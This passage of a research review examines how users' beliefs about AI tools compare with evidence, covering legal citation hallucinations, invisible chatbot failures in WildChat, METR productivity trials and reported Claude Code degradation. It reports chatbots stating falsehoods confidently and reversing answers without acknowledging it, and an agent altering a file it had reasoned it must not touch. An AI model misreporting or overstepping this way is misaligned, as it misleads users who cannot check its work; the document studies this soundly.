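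Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could catch errors added to 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could work in several steps, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All five models had difficulty with the subtler errors.

The database is even less informative about what people believed. A person might file an invented case because they thought the tool had searched for it, or because they knew it might be wrong and were in a hurry. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, November 2026) reported that a British prosecutor's written record had cited a non-existent case, *R v J*, three times. The prosecutor said the citation was an error for a real case with a similar name. The court called this unsatisfactory, but didn't explain how the citation had got there.

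*UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Guardian report that the nonexistent case may have come from an AI-generated summary in a search engine. If so, someone used a search engine and still got an invented case.

### Whether specialist tools invent sources

Early general chatbots without search were very unreliable on legal questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots asked about US federal court cases hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time.

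Legal publishers responded with tools that search before they answer. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool finds documents related to the question in a legal database and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Its rival LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A lawyer might naturally conclude from these claims that the tools don't invent sources.

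In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 202 legal questions, which they registered in advance so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three legal tools and GPT-4 (the 9 April 2024 version), then checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no source.

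| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no search, but this was partly because they often failed to give a full answer. When Ask Practical Law AI did give one, it hallucinated nearly half the time. When only direct answers are counted, neither it nor the Westlaw tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison may even favor the legal tools, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more often.

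The last column is not a rate of invented cases, and LexisNexis's claim may have been true in a narrow sense. Lexis+ AI linked to real documents, but they didn't always support what it wrote. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real opinion from Virginia, written by another judge. The Westlaw tool did invent part of a source when it described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

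Searching can go wrong because the document most similar to the question isn't always the right one. A case may use the same words as the question but come from another state, or a later court may have overturned it. The model can also misread what it finds. The Westlaw tool sometimes reported one side's argument as the court's decision, and in one answer stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided. Lexis+ AI described an earlier ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

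A lawyer who checks one of these answers will find that the link leads to a real decision, and will have to read the decision to discover the problem. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. Length can also make an answer more convincing, as Steyvers and colleagues found with explanations.

LexisNexis has since released Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw a new CoCounsel (August 2025), as LLRX points out in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*. The 2024 error rates may be well out of date for these newer tools, but no public test appears to have measured them in the same way.

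Court records suggest that the newer tools haven't eliminated invented cases. Charlotin's database links CoCounsel to a filing with one invented case and Protégé to a filing with three, both in decisions from 28 April 2026. In another case that month, *Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted companies. These cases are good evidence against the belief that such tools never invent sources, but not quite proof, since lawyers may use several tools and misremember which one supplied a citation. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, for instance, the lawyer named two legal research products, and the court didn't establish which one was responsible.

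An October 2025 comparison was more favourable to AI. The testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. All four scored higher than lawyers doing the research by hand and were within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. The specialist tools did slightly better than ChatGPT overall, but such a small gap is a weak reason to check their answers less. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved.

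### When there is nothing to find

A search helps only if the tool reports when it hasn't found the right source. In October 2026, Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case but was missing the court's statement of what that case decided. The model had to choose the missing statement from five options or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar statement from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

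| Model | Chose a statement when none was correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the worst of six language models | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six | 37.8% |
| Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text | 30.1% |

Gemini chose correctly 88.2% of the time in the ordinary version of the test, where the right statement was always present. A lawyer who knew only that score would badly underestimate the risk when the right authority was missing. In a smaller trial, another model, GPT-6 Luna, reported an average confidence of 91% in its wrong choices. Its stated confidence was still useful, because rejecting every answer with stated confidence below 90% reduced wrong choices to about the same level as letting a model of Jev's type veto them. But finding the right cut-off requires a set of questions with known answers.

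Jev's caution also led it to answer "none of these" to 26.2% of the passages that did have a correct statement. Demir halved the wrong citations by accepting Gemini's answer only when a model of Jev's type agreed with it.

Demir tested mostly inexpensive models at the lowest reasoning setting available, and the models couldn't search for the missing case. The test therefore doesn't measure the error rate of current legal research products, but it shows why adding search doesn't guarantee a sound answer. If the search returns five similar cases and none is right, the model may still pick one.

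More advanced systems still make errors of this kind. Hicks describes a new test by Harvey, a legal AI company, of AI-written legal briefs. The cases cited were real, but even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside or gave up points that their client didn't need to concede. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should check whether a cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date, not just whether it exists.

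### The same belief about different products

The WildChat users who expected web access were wrong about that chatbot, but they would often be right today, since many assistants now search the web, run code and keep memories. Even in 2023, whether such beliefs were right depended on the product. That year OpenAI released a tool that let GPT-4 run Python, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, and later made it a default feature. Two people using GPT-4 in the same week could therefore both have believed it could run code when only one of them had the tool.

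Lin explains why such beliefs are so easy to get wrong. Each of the six misconceptions in Lin's taxonomy stretches something true about language models too far.

| Misconception | What is true | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI is just autocomplete | Developers first train the model to predict text | Later training and added tools change what the product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which texts are more or less likely | Prompts and settings affect which of many possible answers appears |
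| It just memorizes its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | They also combine what they have learned in new ways |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself doesn't change as people use it | The product may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the model itself |
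| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task doesn't show that a model has beliefs or desires |

An assistant can draw on its weights (the numbers set during training), the text of the current conversation, and any separate storage the product provides. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Friday. If both messages are in one conversation, the assistant can probably take the allergy into account. In a new conversation, it can do so only if the product saved the information and retrieves it. Correcting the assistant doesn't normally change its weights, so it may repeat the mistake in a later conversation, even if it acknowledged the correction.

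Users can also underestimate a product. O'Brien and colleagues mention a programmer who thought that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ignored code comments. Someone who believed this might leave private information in a comment. Lin finds a similar problem in academic publishers' policies from April 2026, which warn that a model may lack information from after a certain date. The warning is sensible for a model on its own, but a product built on that model may be able to look up newer information.

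Even a correct belief about a product's features may be wrong about a particular answer, because an assistant that can search doesn't necessarily search every time. And when it does use a feature, the result can still be wrong:

| Belief | In the WildChat chatbot | In a product with the feature | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looked this up | False | True if it searched for this answer | The source may not support the answer |
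| It ran this program | False | True if it ran this version | The program may fail on the user's computer, which may lack other software it needs |
| It remembers what I said last week | False | True if it saved and retrieved that detail | The detail may be out of date |

Users can sometimes add a missing feature themselves. Hicks describes a free way to connect several AI assistants to CourtListener, a database of US court records, so they can look up real cases. A separate CourtListener tool checks whether a cited case exists, but a person still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

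O'Brien and colleagues suggest that chatbots use icons or a short list to show which features they have and which common ones they lack. This would have helped the WildChat users who pasted in links. It would help less in a product that can search but doesn't always, because users would also need to know whether it had searched for the answer they were reading.

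## Failures that users do not report or notice

People who don't check an AI's answers often believe they would notice if it went wrong. But someone who asks for a summary of a long contract they haven't read, for example, has nothing to compare it with, so they may miss an omitted clause even if they expect a bad summary to look bad. Researchers can test part of this belief with chat logs, which record whether users react when an answer fails them.

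### Where the conversations came from

The best-known public collection of such logs is WildChat, the source of the programmers' conversations that O'Brien and colleagues read. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected the logs from April 2023 to May 2024 through two free chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to consent twice before starting, and the second notice said their data "may be published or shared", according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The paper that introduced the collection, *WildChat* (2024), describes 1 million conversations.

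These users weren't typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations but only 5.1% of Copilot ones, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. WildChat users as a whole had habits most like those of Copilot's heaviest users.

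### Counting failures without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 168,563 WildChat conversations. The model tagged each conversation with signals such as a missed goal, a self-contradiction or false confidence, and judged its overall quality. They counted a failure as "invisible" if the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating a request.

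| Result | Conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 138,923 | 82% |
| Failure with no overt sign from the user | 23,058 | 14% |
| Failure with an overt sign | 6,582 | 4% |

Of all conversations, 29,640 (18%) were labeled as failing to meet the user's goal, and 78% of those failures were invisible. A company that counted only complaints would have put the failure rate at 4%.

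One of the labelled conversations shows how hard it is to tell what a user noticed. The user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the chatbot answered Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and the chatbot answered Chicago without acknowledging that its first answer was wrong. The labelling model assigned the conversation to two types of invisible failure. But the user almost repeated the first question right after seeing the numbers, so they may well have spotted the contradiction and been testing the chatbot.

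### How far the numbers depend on the labeller

To check the labels, Potts and Sudhof had two newer models repeat the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of failure types, but GPT-5.2 put far more failures into the catch-all type for those that fit no other description. Potts and Sudhof think GPT-5.2 did this because it was worse at tagging signals and so attached fewer tags.

A later revision of the paper changed both the method and the model. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first tagged each conversation with signals. Opus 4.6 then classified each conversation from a short report of those tags, without rereading the conversation.

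| | Original analysis | Revised analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Share that failed | 18% | 63% |
| Failures that were invisible | 78% | 79% |
| Failures that were invisible, in conversations of several turns | 54.7% | 50% |

Most failures in both analyses were invisible, meaning they drew no overt reaction from the user. Their share hardly changed, but the measured failure rate more than tripled. The revised method probably catches smaller faults, such as ignoring one of several instructions. It also has a "mixed" category, which accounts for 9% of failures, for conversations in which the user caught one problem and missed another.

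When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both classified conversations from the tag reports, they agreed on 94% of decisions about whether and how visibly a conversation had failed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both had the same reports and therefore inherited the same mistakes. When they read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86%. They agreed even less on some of the underlying tags once chance is taken into account. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

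κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the tag "factual error", kappa was only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

People find these judgments difficult too. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people to judge whether chatbots had completed users' tasks. The two judges agreed on 62% of the conversations, and their kappa of 0.25 implies that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Some WildChat conversations had no clear task to complete. A user might just write "Hi", and a model has to label the conversation that follows as a success or failure.

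### The types, and where they occur

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops without comment, although the goal is unmet |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user meant |
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
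| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the AI keeps giving much the same output |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user fixes only part of a problem |
| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet for no reason that fits the other types |

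In the revised analysis, walkaways were the most common type, and silent mismatches and confidence traps were also frequent. Each of these three types outnumbered all the purely visible failures. The catch-all type appeared in only ten conversations. The definitions are a little inconsistent, though, since a user who keeps correcting the AI in a death spiral is openly signaling trouble.

Failures in software development were the most likely to be visible. When a program crashes, the user can see that something is wrong, and many programmers in WildChat pasted the error message into the chat. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing. If a user asks for a melancholy story and gets one that is only slow, no error message appears, and the user may decide that the story is good enough. Confidence traps were more typical of factual questions, where users often don't know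 enough to recognise a wrong answer.

Some AI errors are easier to notice than others, which could distort users' folk theories about where AI fails. A person who uses a chatbot for both code and history questions will see most of the bad code fail, but may never learn that some dates were wrong. That person could reasonably conclude that the chatbot is worse at code, even if its error rate is the same for both.

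### What a silent user may have noticed

Users may have noticed some of the failures counted in the 78% figure without reporting them. Someone who spots a useless answer may close the window, ask a colleague or fix the answer by hand. People using a free, anonymous chatbot have little reason to tell it about its mistakes. The ambiguity is clearest in walkaways, where the user's departure is itself the evidence of failure, because both disgusted and satisfied users may leave.

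In the revised sample, 63% of conversations consisted of one message and one answer. These users sent nothing after the answer that could show a reaction, so if such a conversation fails, the failure will almost always count as invisible.

One-message conversations contain no user reply to the answer, which accounts for much of the difference between the 78% of failures that were invisible overall and the 54.7% in conversations of several turns. If every failure in a one-message conversation counted as invisible, these percentages imply that about half of all failures came from such conversations. The 54.7% is therefore the better guide to how often users who continue a conversation don't mention a failure. It may still be too high as an estimate of how often they don't notice one, because the last answer in a longer conversation also has no reply.

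The labelling model may also have missed some signs of dissatisfaction. In *WildFeedback* (2024), a GPT model found only 48.4% of the dissatisfaction that human readers found, and 83.3% of the cases it flagged were correct. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made errors at the same rates, the true number of visible failures would be about 11,300 instead of 6,582, and the invisible share would fall from 78% to about 62%. Sonnet 4.5 is a much newer model and was probably better at this, but the 78% figure is still sensitive to missed complaints.

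Experiments are better than logs at showing whether people notice errors, because researchers can ask participants directly. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong answers even when their task was to judge the answers. People therefore miss many mistakes, but the WildChat percentages are a poor measure of how many.

### Would newer models fail in the same way?

The WildChat models are now obsolete, so Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate which failures would last. In the original analysis, they separated failures caused by a lack of knowledge or skill from those caused by how the model interacts with the user. They estimated that 94% of failures involving interaction would persist even with a more capable model.

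In one example, a teacher asked a chatbot for directions, in 75 words, for running the first meeting of a group of colleagues. The chatbot wrote something generic and too long without asking about the subject or the pupils' age. The analysis treated this as purely an interaction problem, on the grounds that the model had plenty of information about such groups but tended to produce text when it should have asked a question. That seems a bit too simple, since keeping to a word limit is also a skill, and a better model might well manage it.

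In another example, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm was entitled to parental leave, and the chatbot said yes. The model marking the answer faulted it for omitting a minimum period of employment, and predicted that a future chatbot with the right facts would still sound too sure about employment law. A reader who doesn't know Swedish law can't easily tell which of the two was right, and this difficulty applies to the whole method.

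The revised paper replaced this 94% estimate with a more direct test. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 one-message conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same messages. The original answers failed 41.7% of the time, while these newer models failed less than 10% of the time. If 94% of the failures had persisted, the rate would still have been about 39%. The estimate covered only failures involving interaction, so both results can be right only if such failures made up no more than about a quarter of the total.

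The behaviour behind the estimate partly persisted. The original chatbot went ahead without asking a clarifying question in 39.5% of the conversations, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21.7%. Sonnet also gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the original chatbot. Newer models may still guess what users want, but more accurately.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because three of the four models that wrote the answers also helped tag them and may have overlooked their own mistakes. Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, but this result provides almost no evidence about users, who never saw the new answers and so could not have objected to them.

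### Users who push back

A follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and added a label for the user's skill with AI. About 16% of the sample used versions of one popular template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The template often gave poor results, and a person who pastes it in may not react like someone who wrote the request. Potts and Sudhof therefore removed these conversations from the main comparison, along with another group that seemed to come from an automated account in an online game.

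| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were purely visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share that were purely invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Conversations with a purely visible failure | 38% | 3% |
| Conversations with a purely invisible failure | 14% | 21% |

The last two rows follow from the others. The most fluent users encountered more failures overall, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but they let fewer pass without any reaction. On this evidence, a user who rarely sees an AI fail might be giving it easy work or missing its mistakes.

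These data don't establish that skill with AI helps people notice errors, because the labelling model assigned fluency labels based on the same conversations. Refining a request over several turns counted as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence, so a user who objects to bad answers is more likely to be labelled fluent. Statistical adjustments for the length and difficulty of the conversation don't remove this overlap. To test whether fluency helps users notice errors, researchers would need to measure it separately, perhaps with a quiz beforehand.

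### What people complain about in public

Public complaints come from people who noticed a problem and thought it worth writing about. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected discussions of seven chatbots from 51 Reddit communities, posted between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the problems into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 200 examples that the researchers had also coded, it chose the right category 87% of the time.

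The largest category was "Valid and Reliable", which covers tools that give false information or don't do their job. This broadly agrees with the chat logs, where false statements and unmet requests are also common. But the categories are too broad to show whether the public complains about silent mismatches or confidence traps in proportion to how often they happen.

Other complaints have no counterpart in Potts and Sudhof's list. Discussions of Gemini were more associated with privacy, those of GPT with safety and fairness, and those of Claude with security. A user may worry about who will read a conversation even when the chatbot did exactly what they asked, and that worry won't appear in a log that records only whether the task succeeded. Users also can't post about errors they never discover, such as an invented date.

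Li and colleagues also collected top-ranking posts, which other Reddit users had helped promote. A chatbot that insults somebody makes a better story than one that slightly misreads a request for a cover letter, so people who learn about AI from such posts will hear far more about memorable failures than dull ones. The differences between chatbots may also reflect who discusses each one and what was in the news, so they aren't evidence that Gemini is worse for privacy than its rivals.

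### Developers who thought they were faster

Users can also be wrong about whether a tool is helping them overall. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' beliefs about their speed with the time their work took. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran the study. The 16 developers maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

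They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use it. Those who could mostly worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

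The results look like this for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down by a measured 19%, with a wide margin of error from 2% to 39%. They believed it had saved them 20% of their time, which is well outside that range. They had forecast a saving of 24%, 43 percentage points from the measured result, and after months in the study their average estimate was only 4 points closer.

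The developers had recorded the times themselves, so they already had the evidence against their belief, but it was hard to use. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and nobody did the same task both ways. A developer who finished a bug fix in two hours with AI couldn't know how long it would have taken without it. To discover a slowdown, developers would have had to compare their average times with and without AI and allow for the difficulty of the tasks, which few people do with their own work.

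The setting may not have favoured AI, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless elsewhere. The result is strong evidence that people can use a tool repeatedly and still misjudge its effect, but weak evidence about how much today's tools help.

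A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error include no change. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept certain tasks out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

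A participant in the first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, had also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant could accept having been slower with AI a few months earlier, but found a slowdown "much much harder to believe now".

The developers' belief that AI speeds up their work is probably closer to the truth today. If so, that is mostly because the tools have improved, since the developers already held this belief when the first trial measured a slowdown. Their reluctance to work without AI also makes the belief harder for researchers and the developers themselves to test.

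Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up most, even if they misjudge the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, compared with 6% overall. However, a difference of that size in such selective data could easily be misleading.

Self-reports have become much more optimistic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They thought it increased the *value* of their work by less, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because a person can use AI to build a chart quickly without needing the chart. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could inspect the published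 work of only two, and were confident that both had overstated the increase.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may have adjusted their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. If the first explanation is right, reading about somebody else's measured results changed the staff's beliefs more than months of personal experience had changed the developers' beliefs.

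### What long use teaches

Hicke and Tomlinson followed Copilot users over six months in 2024 and found that the share of completed tasks rose by only 0% to 2%. We might expect a larger rise if people learned from experience where a chatbot fails. Frequent users did complete more tasks than occasional ones, but they had behaved differently from early on. Changes among Copilot users as a group came mostly from newcomers, whose habits differed from those of earlier users.

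This is discouraging, but the study's measure of success was weak. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which often labelled clearly worded requests as completed. A user who learned to check every date would show no improvement by this measure. The study also found that people tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task towards the end of their recorded use than at the beginning. Some had presumably found what the chatbot did well for them. But a user who gives up on a task after one bad result won't find out when a newer model can do it.

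*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* draws on interviews with 36 graduate students in 2025, 35 of whom used language models. It describes a cycle that starts when a student notices a failure, such as an invented fact, that reveals a risk. The student takes precautions, such as checking certain answers, changing the prompt or not using the tool for certain tasks. The student then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, such as the time saved or the fear of falling behind colleagues, and keeps using the tool until the next failure.

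Users sometimes learn from failures. A student who stops asking for references after finding a fake one has noticed a failure pattern and acted on it. But justifying the tool with "everyone else uses it" keeps the student using it without helping them predict its errors. Users who excuse a failure as they might a colleague's slip can also keep a belief about the tool that the failure should have changed.

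The interviewers asked students to recall times when a model had failed, so they heard only about failures that someone had noticed. A student who accepts a false but plausible summary of a paper has no reason to start checking summaries, and may count it as another success.

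## Believing that a model has been made worse

People who use one AI tool for months often come to believe that it has got worse, and many add that the company did it on purpose, usually to save money. Graded answers from two dates can show that a product got worse, but not why. Evidence about motive is much harder to find, because outsiders have little except the company's own account and the timing of events. Users may also have become harder to please while the product stayed the same.

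### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions on the same questions. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

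Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first answer to the second. In the programming test, the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as it stood. The code itself might have been fine.

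Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that weren't prime to the test, and accuracy then fell from 84% to 51%. This drop was much smaller than in the first test, but 51% is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first test was weak evidence about ability, but the new formatting was still a failure for a business whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026; a different Chen) cites the dispute's original measurements as evidence that a model can change while keeping its name. None of the measurements suggest that OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to get worse.

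### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

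The second bug, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally made Claude choose very unlikely pieces of text. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error.

The third bug affected how Claude chose each piece of text. The software around a model often keeps only the few most probable next pieces and picks from those. On one type of chip, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them, and a fault in that method sometimes returned completely wrong pieces. An earlier workaround had accidentally hidden the fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

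Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and these didn't catch the bugs. A fault like the first one can go unnoticed in an average score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. Its overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, and by 3.2 points if 16% do.

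The harm to individual users could be much greater, because the faulty routing was "sticky", meaning that someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one request misrouted during the period. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted. One programmer could therefore have had problems all week while a colleague using the same model noticed none. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also points to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

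### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints was mainly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes to Claude Code and two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. Models reached directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

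| Change | Dates in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less before acting |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive in some sessions |
| Limit on the length of its messages | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

Effort is a setting for how long Claude reasons. At the "high" setting, it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". In internal tests, "medium" had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. A message in the program explained the change, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default.

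The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that it can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic decided to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. Claude might work out that it must not alter a certain file, for example, and later alter it because the program had cleared that reasoning. The bug also made the program reprocess more text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

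This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, a case that is easy to leave out of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Some of its staff weren't using the version that customers had, and InfoQ (2026) also blames this for the missed warnings. Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the public version.

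The length limit was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop.

A loss that small is hard to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, researchers need to test each version on about 2,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, assuming each version gets different tasks. A user can't reliably notice such a change from a few dozen tasks. But an average loss of 3 percentage points could hide a much larger loss on some kinds of work, so users who complained may have noticed a real decline.

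### What 6,852 session files showed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, some users tried to measure the decline themselves. The best-known analysis appeared in early April on GitHub, a website for sharing code. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's review of the affair, Laurenzo posted it and Ben Vanik analysed the data. Claude wrote the full text, Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April.

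| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows are good evidence that Claude was working differently, because they count actions that the program recorded at the time. An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break something. Anthropic then admitted that it had made Claude Code worse in March, but the two accounts don't necessarily confirm each other.

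The decline in the logs overlaps little with the changes Anthropic reported, though. Files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The bug that erased reasoning began six days before the logs end, and the length limit came after them. That leaves the lower default effort as the main possible explanation. But in the Hacker News forum discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the analysis's author said that Claude had been reasoning too little even with effort set to maximum. If the logged sessions used that setting, the changes Anthropic reported explain very little of the decline.

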